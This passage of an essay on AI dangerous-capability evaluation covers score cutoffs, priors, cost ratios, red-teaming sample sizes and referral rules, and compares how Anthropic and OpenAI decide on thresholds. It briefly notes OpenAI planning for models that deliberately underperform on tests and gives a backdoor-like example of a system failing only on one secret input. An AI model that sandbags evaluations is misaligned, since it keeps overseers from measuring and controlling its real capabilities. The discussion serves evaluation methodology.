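The same limit applies to red teaming. Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* of a procedure as the most that one result can shift the odds within a given budget. For example, a red team might use 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, to distinguish a risky model from an acceptable one that produces harmful outputs half as often. If the risky model produces them on 1% of prompts, a run with no harmful outputs favors safety by almost 14 to 1. At a cost ratio of 100, that result could clear a model whose prior probability of being risky is as high as 12%.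 If the rate is 0.1%, the same result favors safety by only 1.3 to 1 and could clear a model with a prior of at most 1.3%.

Unlike a test with a fixed set of tasks, red teaming can offset a higher prior if testers have the resources to run more independent trials. Each doubling of the prior odds requires about 138 more clean prompts if the risky model's rate is 1%, and about 13,900 more if it is 0.01%. Similar prompts each provide less evidence, so testers need about 1.9 times as many if the prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family.

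## What to do when no good cutoff exists

Al-Labadi and colleagues analyzed COVID-19 data to find an age above which patients should get extra medical attention. If a missed death counts the same as a false alarm, the best age cutoff in their data misses 92% of deaths, so it is no help for that purpose.

Al-Labadi and colleagues then tried fixed weights for the two error rates. Dividing the weight on misses by the weight on false alarms gives the effective odds, Ω. With 52 deaths among 646 men, each choice of weights therefore implies a cost ratio:

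| Weight on misses | Best cutoff (years) | Deaths missed | Survivors flagged | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85.5 | 92% | 0.8% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 65.1 | 37% | 18% | 11 |
| 0.7 | 56.7 | 16% | 36% | 27 |
| 0.9 | 35.7 | 0.3% | 75% | 103 |

If a missed death is 27 times as bad as needless attention, using the cutoff of 56.7 does about 27% less harm than giving every man extra attention. Al-Labadi and colleagues conclude that age alone doesn't seem to be a useful classifier, though they leave the decision to doctors. They also suggest that some unnecessary treatment may not matter much. If they are right, a missed death is much worse than needless attention, and age is useful after all. Before giving up on a test, an evaluator should check what relative weighting of misses and false alarms made it look useless.

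Sometimes the costs are right and there is still no useful cutoff. On the invented test with averages of 40 and 50 and standard deviations of 10 for safe models and 15 for dangerous ones, no score can clear a model if the prior is 5% and the cost ratio is 100. Declaring every model safe would cost as much as 500 false alarms per 100 models. The alternatives compare as follows, in the same units:

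| Response | What the evaluator has to assume | Expected cost per 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| Declare every model dangerous | Effective odds are above 1 | 95 |
| Use the cutoff with the lowest sum of error rates (49) | Effective odds are 1 | 255 |
| Allow a miss rate of at most 5% (cutoff of 25) | The low end of dangerous models' scores is known | 113 |
| Refer doubtful models to a definitive test that costs half as much as a false alarm | Such a test exists | 50 |
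| Average four tests of the same quality (cutoff of 38) | Errors on the four tests are independent | 90, plus the price of three more tests |

### Acting on the prior alone

To choose between blanket rules, the evaluator only has to know whether Ω is above or below 1. Suppose a panel can agree only that the prior is between 5% and 40% and that the cost ratio is between 20 and 100. Ω could then be anywhere from 1.05 to 67, but it is always above 1, so declaring every model dangerous is better than declaring every model safe.

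If the plausible values of Ω fall on both sides of 1, it is harder to choose a blanket rule. For example, with a cost ratio of 100 and a prior between 0.5% and 5%, Ω is between 0.5 and 5.3. Learning more about the prior could then be more useful than repeating a weak test.

Declaring every model dangerous produces a false alarm for every safe one, so the rule is most attractive when safeguards are cheap. Extending safeguards already built for one model to the next may cost little. In its report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic notes that whether a model has crossed the threshold matters less once the necessary safeguards are in place. If a false alarm becomes a tenth as costly, a miss-to-false-alarm cost ratio of 100 rises to 1,000, and the probability of danger that justifies safeguards falls from about 1% to 0.1%.

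This reasoning applies only to safeguards that would be adequate if the model were dangerous. For example, a developer that treats all its models as able to help novices build known weapons still has to decide which models could help specialists invent new weapons.

### Choosing a cutoff by another criterion

Statistical software lets users choose a cutoff in many ways without stating a prior or how bad each type of error would be. Thiele and Hirschfeld (2020) describe *cutpointr*, a package that offers more than a dozen. The most widely used criterion is to maximize *Youden's index*, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. Other criteria make the two error rates as equal as possible, or minimize one while capping the other.

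Maximizing Youden's index is equivalent to setting Ω to 1. At a prior of 5%, this treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is actually 100 times as bad, the Youden cutoff of 49 misses 47% of dangerous models, and its expected loss is almost three times that of declaring every model dangerous.

A cap on the miss rate can be a bad rule when dangerous models' scores are widely spread, even though it sounds safer and people who can't agree on how bad each kind of error is may still agree on a cap. On the same test, a cap of 5% requires a cutoff of about 25, which flags 93% of safe models. That cutoff beats both blanket rules only if Ω is between 0.98 and 1.42. A stricter cap of 1% lowers the cutoff to 15, where the evaluator clears 1% of dangerous models but only 0.6% of safe ones, which is worse than clearing 1% of all models at random.

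Cutoffs estimated from small samples are also unreliable. Thiele and Hirschfeld warn that the cutoff that performs best in a sample varies greatly from one sample to the next and looks better than it is. They cite a 1994 paper by Altman and colleagues, who found that studies of prognostic markers in breast cancer had arrived at highly conflicting cutoffs.

The COVID-19 data have the same weakness. The cutoff of 65.1 years is supposed to be the best when the error rates are weighted equally, but 56.7 years looks better because the estimated error rates add up to 52% there and 55% at 65.1. The plausible range for the best equal-weight cutoff runs from 55.5 to 72.3 years.

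One remedy is *bootstrapping*. The analyst draws many new samples from the original data, with replacement, finds the best cutoff in each, and averages the results. This makes the estimated cutoff more stable, but it can't make up for having few or no confirmed dangerous models.

### Referring doubtful models for further testing

An evaluator who can't decide from the score can postpone the verdict and pay for a better test. Let the cost of a false alarm be 1, the cost of a miss R, and the cost of a referral r, and suppose that the further test always gives the right answer. If p is the probability that a model is dangerous given its score, the expected costs are:

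- 1 − p for declaring it dangerous
- R·p for declaring it safe
- r for referring it

Referral is cheapest when r is below both of the other costs, which means when

r/R < p < 1 − r

This is *Chow's rule*, after C. K. Chow. When the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, the two probabilities correspond to two cutoffs. The evaluator clears models below the lower one, flags models above the upper one, and refers the rest. If r is more than R/(1 + R), the interval is empty and a single cutoff is better.

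Suppose an evaluator uses the weaker invented test, which has equal spreads, when prevalence is 10%, a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and a referral is half as bad as a false alarm. The evaluator should refer any model with a probability of danger between 5.6% and 50%. Because the prior odds are 1 to 9, these limits correspond to likelihood ratios of 0.53 and 9, or scores of 39 and 67.

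With these two cutoffs, the evaluator refers 58% of models, and the expected loss is equivalent to 41 false alarms per 100 models. The loss is 56 with the best single cutoff and 50 if the evaluator refers every model. The score is useful here because it lets the evaluator skip the expensive test for models that don't need it.

The score is almost worthless when no useful cutoff exists. With a prior of 5% and a cost ratio of 100, a model can be cleared without referral only if its probability of being dangerous is below 0.5%, but no score brings that probability below 2.3%. The evaluator therefore flags the few models that score above 69 and refers the rest, so referral largely replaces the original test. The resulting cost is 49.8, compared with 50.0 for referring every model regardless of score.

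No follow-up test for catastrophic capabilities is certain to be right, and its errors add to the cost of referral. If the follow-up misses 5% of dangerous models, those misses add an expected cost of 0.05 × R × p per model. Here that is 25 per 100 models, which raises the cost of referring all of them from 50 to 75. Referral still costs less than declaring every model dangerous, which costs 95, but if the follow-up missed 10% of dangerous models, referral would cost 100.

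The loss from referral, r, also depends on whether the model is restricted or in public use while it is being tested. Keeping it under strict controls delays its benefits. If it is already in public use, r includes any harm it causes before the result arrives, and can then be much larger than the price of the test.

### Combining several tests

An evaluator can also average the scores from several tests. Suppose each of n tests separates dangerous from safe models by d standard deviations, and that within each group, scores on any two tests have a correlation of ρ. Averaging leaves the gap between the groups unchanged but shrinks the variance to (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n of its original value. The new separation is therefore

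d × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With even odds, equal costs and a separation of 1 for each test, the error rates are:

| Number of tests | Independent | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 4 | 16% | 21% | 26% |
| 16 | 2% | 16% | 25% |
| No limit | 0% | 13% | 24% |

Even an unlimited number of tests is worth no more than 1/ρ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, that is only two.

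Correlation between tests also determines whether averaging their scores can produce a useful cutoff when a single test has none. On the test with no useful cutoff, the most reassuring score is 2.2 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one, and the evaluator needs a ratio of at least 5.3. Averaging four independent tests of the same kind raises the highest ratio to 7.4. The best cutoff then clears 31% of safe models and 5% of dangerous ones, and the expected loss is 6% lower than from declaring every model dangerous, not counting the expense of the extra tests. If the correlation is 0.5, averaging four tests raises the ratio only to 2.8, and no number of tests would raise it above 3.3.

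Scores on real tests of dangerous capabilities are probably substantially correlated. A model that knows a lot of biology will do well on several knowledge tests whether or not it could help someone in a laboratory, and a model that refuses a dangerous question on one test may well refuse on others. So a new kind of evidence, such as a trial with people, is likely to add more information than another set of questions.

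Correlation between tests can also help. Suppose safe and dangerous models have the same average score on a test of general biology, and that within each group this score correlates at 0.8 with the score on the dangerous-capability test. The general test can't distinguish the groups by itself, but the evaluator can use it to subtract the part of the dangerous-capability score that reflects general knowledge. This raises the separation from 1 to 1.67 and cuts the error rate from 31% to 20%, which is lower than the rate for four tests with a correlation of 0.5. The gain is smaller if dangerous models also know more general biology.

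### How many harmless results clear a model

In red teaming, an evaluator can clear a model once enough harmless results have brought the effective odds below 1. If a risky model produces harmful outputs at a rate h and an acceptable model does so half as often, as Kaur assumes, the number needed is

n = ln(Ω) / ln[(1 − h/2) / (1 − h)]

If clearing a risky model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, the formula gives:

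| Prior probability that the model is risky | h = 1% | h = 0.1% | h = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 10% | 478 | 4,813 | 48,156 |
| 2% | 142 | 1,426 | 14,266 |

The harm rate affects the number of prompts needed far more than the prior does. Lowering the prior from 50% to 2% divides that number by about six, but a harm rate a hundred times lower multiplies it by a hundred. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for every prior in the first column, only the 2% prior in the second, and none in the third.

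At some point a larger test stops being practical. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, harmless results can't halve the odds that a model is risky if its harm rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur argues that in such cases evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

Skilled red teamers need far fewer attempts, but only if their method usually fails against acceptable models. If it succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign is 9 times as likely with an acceptable model as with a risky one. If it instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns are only 7.6 times as likely with an acceptable model.

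Kaur also warns against counting every prompt in a campaign as a separate trial. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, that is one trial. Almost no developers report how often their method succeeds against a model known to have the capability, although Kaur says they routinely build such models.

**Tests for an absent capability.** *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) treats the question as a hypothesis test. The evaluator chooses a worrying success rate and asks whether the results would be improbable if the model's true rate were that high. If the worrying rate is 1% and the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model at that rate, 299 failures in a row are enough to clear the model. If the model succeeds once, the evaluator needs 473 attempts in total.

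Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also develop a *sequential test*, in which the evaluator recalculates the likelihood ratio after each attempt and stops once the evidence is strong enough in either direction. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average. The saving matters most when attempts are long agentic tasks that are expensive to run and grade.

Testing for several capabilities requires more attempts per capability, because each test is another chance to clear a model wrongly. To keep the total risk at 5% across ten capabilities, the evaluator can allow 0.5% for each (the Bonferroni correction). Each capability then needs 528 failures in a row instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited evaluations had reported negative results with too few trials to support the policy claims made for them.

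Passing such a test may still not be enough to clear a model, because the 5% standard doesn't account for the prior probability of danger or how bad a miss would be. Even if a model without the capability would never succeed, 299 failures favor absence by only about 20 to 1. When a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, that is enough to clear a model only if its prior probability of danger was below about 17%.

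More trials can't settle every question. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when results on some tasks can support a claim about all of them. They work out how many tests are sufficient for claims about average performance across several environments. They also prove that testing only a system's inputs and outputs can't, in general, establish with certainty that it always follows a rule, even for simple systems such as logic circuits of limited size. For instance, a circuit could behave correctly on every input except one secret string. A developer can therefore use tests to support the claim that a model rarely gives dangerous help, but not the claim that it never will.

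The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) concludes that arguments that a model is incapable of serious harm can be adequate for weak models, but that confidence in them should fall as results approach the threshold. The score distributions of safe and dangerous models are also most likely to overlap near the threshold.

### How developers decide

Anthropic used to have something close to a two-way rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the model had crossed them but had a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3, in place. A model close to a threshold, but not known to be over it, therefore needed the stronger safeguards.

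The new version of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, still lists capability thresholds, but Anthropic now relies less on ruling a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. In the July update of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy asks instead for "analysis and arguments making a strong case for safety."

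Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models' capabilities, how they could cause harm, and the safeguards in place. The report must also explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision.

The August 2026 Risk Report shows why a fixed cutoff can stop working. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, and that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities." If every recent model gets nearly full marks on a test, any cutoff on that test will treat almost all of them the same way.

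According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but judges that they fall short of the new threshold. Rewording a threshold can change a verdict as much as moving a cutoff can, even when the scores stay the same.

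A reasonable argument for the new wording is that "significant help" could describe a good search engine. But critics can't tell how much the change matters unless Anthropic also publishes the verdict under the old definition.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a procedure that resembles a two-cutoff rule. Staff first run automated tests with "indicative thresholds" set in advance. If a model stays below all of them, an internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability. Otherwise the group can declare that the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for "deep dives" such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies. The framework gives no score above which a model automatically counts as dangerous. The group relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence," and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

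The framework also accounts for tests that underestimate a model. OpenAI treats the capability testers elicit as a lower bound. If a model deliberately underperforms, OpenAI plans either to work around this or to use a conservative upper estimate of its capability.

OpenAI sometimes applies safeguards before it has proof that they are necessary, as it did in 2025 when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that the company began planning that December on the assumption that new models could pose a High risk. Planning this way is close to declaring every new model dangerous at that level, although OpenAI still tests its models and can rate them lower.

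The most consequential case was the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI isolated the model's testing environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. It also delayed parts of the model's development and release while it did more testing. On September 1, it concluded that the model did meet the threshold.

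This was a referral with precautions in place while the tests continued. The precautions were milder than the 2025 framework might suggest, since it called for halting further development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. A false alarm does less harm if it triggers a partial pause rather than a complete halt, so a developer can justify a partial pause at a lower probability of danger.

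The later tests confirmed OpenAI's suspicion, but a precaution can be justified even if it turns out to be unnecessary. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should take precautions when the probability of a dangerous capability is 1%. At that threshold, 99 of every 100 precautions would be unnecessary, but the policy would still be correct. Developers also can't apply "cannot rule out" literally as a standard, because no finite test rules out a capability completely. A developer that uses the phrase has some probability in mind below which it would stop worrying, and OpenAI hasn't published one.

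### The case for judgement and the case against it

Holistic judgement is consistent with the theory behind cutoffs, because Bayes' rule requires the evaluator to use all the evidence, not just one score. Expert opinion, results from earlier models and known flaws in a test can change the estimated probability that a model is dangerous. Capability thresholds may also be fairly abstract, as Shah and colleagues point out, so someone has to judge how much weight to give each proxy test.

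Judgement can also prevent unnecessary work. For some models that don't advance the frontier, Anthropic may skip expensive investigations such as uplift trials, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment.

A written case, such as a risk report, can reveal more than a score. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was at first skeptical of these reports but came to value them. He found that the August report disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic could have kept to itself.

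The main argument against relying on judgement is that outsiders can't check it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report with access to unpublished material (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and found significant problems with the rigor of the argument. Anthropic's conclusion could still have been correct, but a reader without METR's access would have had trouble seeing how weak the support was. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

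A judgement can also leave the prior and the harm from each kind of error unstated. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. If "some uncertainty" meant a 5% chance that the model had the capability, and missing a CB-2 model were more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm, Anthropic should have applied the CB-2 safeguards even though the model probably lacked the capability. A verdict that a model "does not cross the threshold" conflates whether the model is probably dangerous with whether to treat it as dangerous.

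The burden of a false alarm depends on what those safeguards are, and Anthropic's policy contains two versions. For models above CB-2, Anthropic itself plans to extend protections like its existing ones to more uses and to advise governments about the most worrying threats. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the whole industry, under which even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to steal the model or reliably get around its safeguards. Meeting that standard would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND. A false alarm is much less burdensome under Anthropic's own plan, so the same 5% doubt could justify that plan but not the industry-wide standard.

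To make these assumptions visible while still using judgement, developers would need to publish the probability of danger before and after testing, the cost ratio, and the results that would have changed the verdict. An expert panel can supply ranges for the probabilities and the cost ratio. If the verdict is the same throughout those ranges, critics have little reason to argue over exact values. If it changes, they know which assumption to challenge.

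Kaur proposes a reporting form for red teaming that includes the prior odds, the cost ratio, the number of independent trials, and the method's success rate against a model known to be dangerous. Current reports give much less information. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials.
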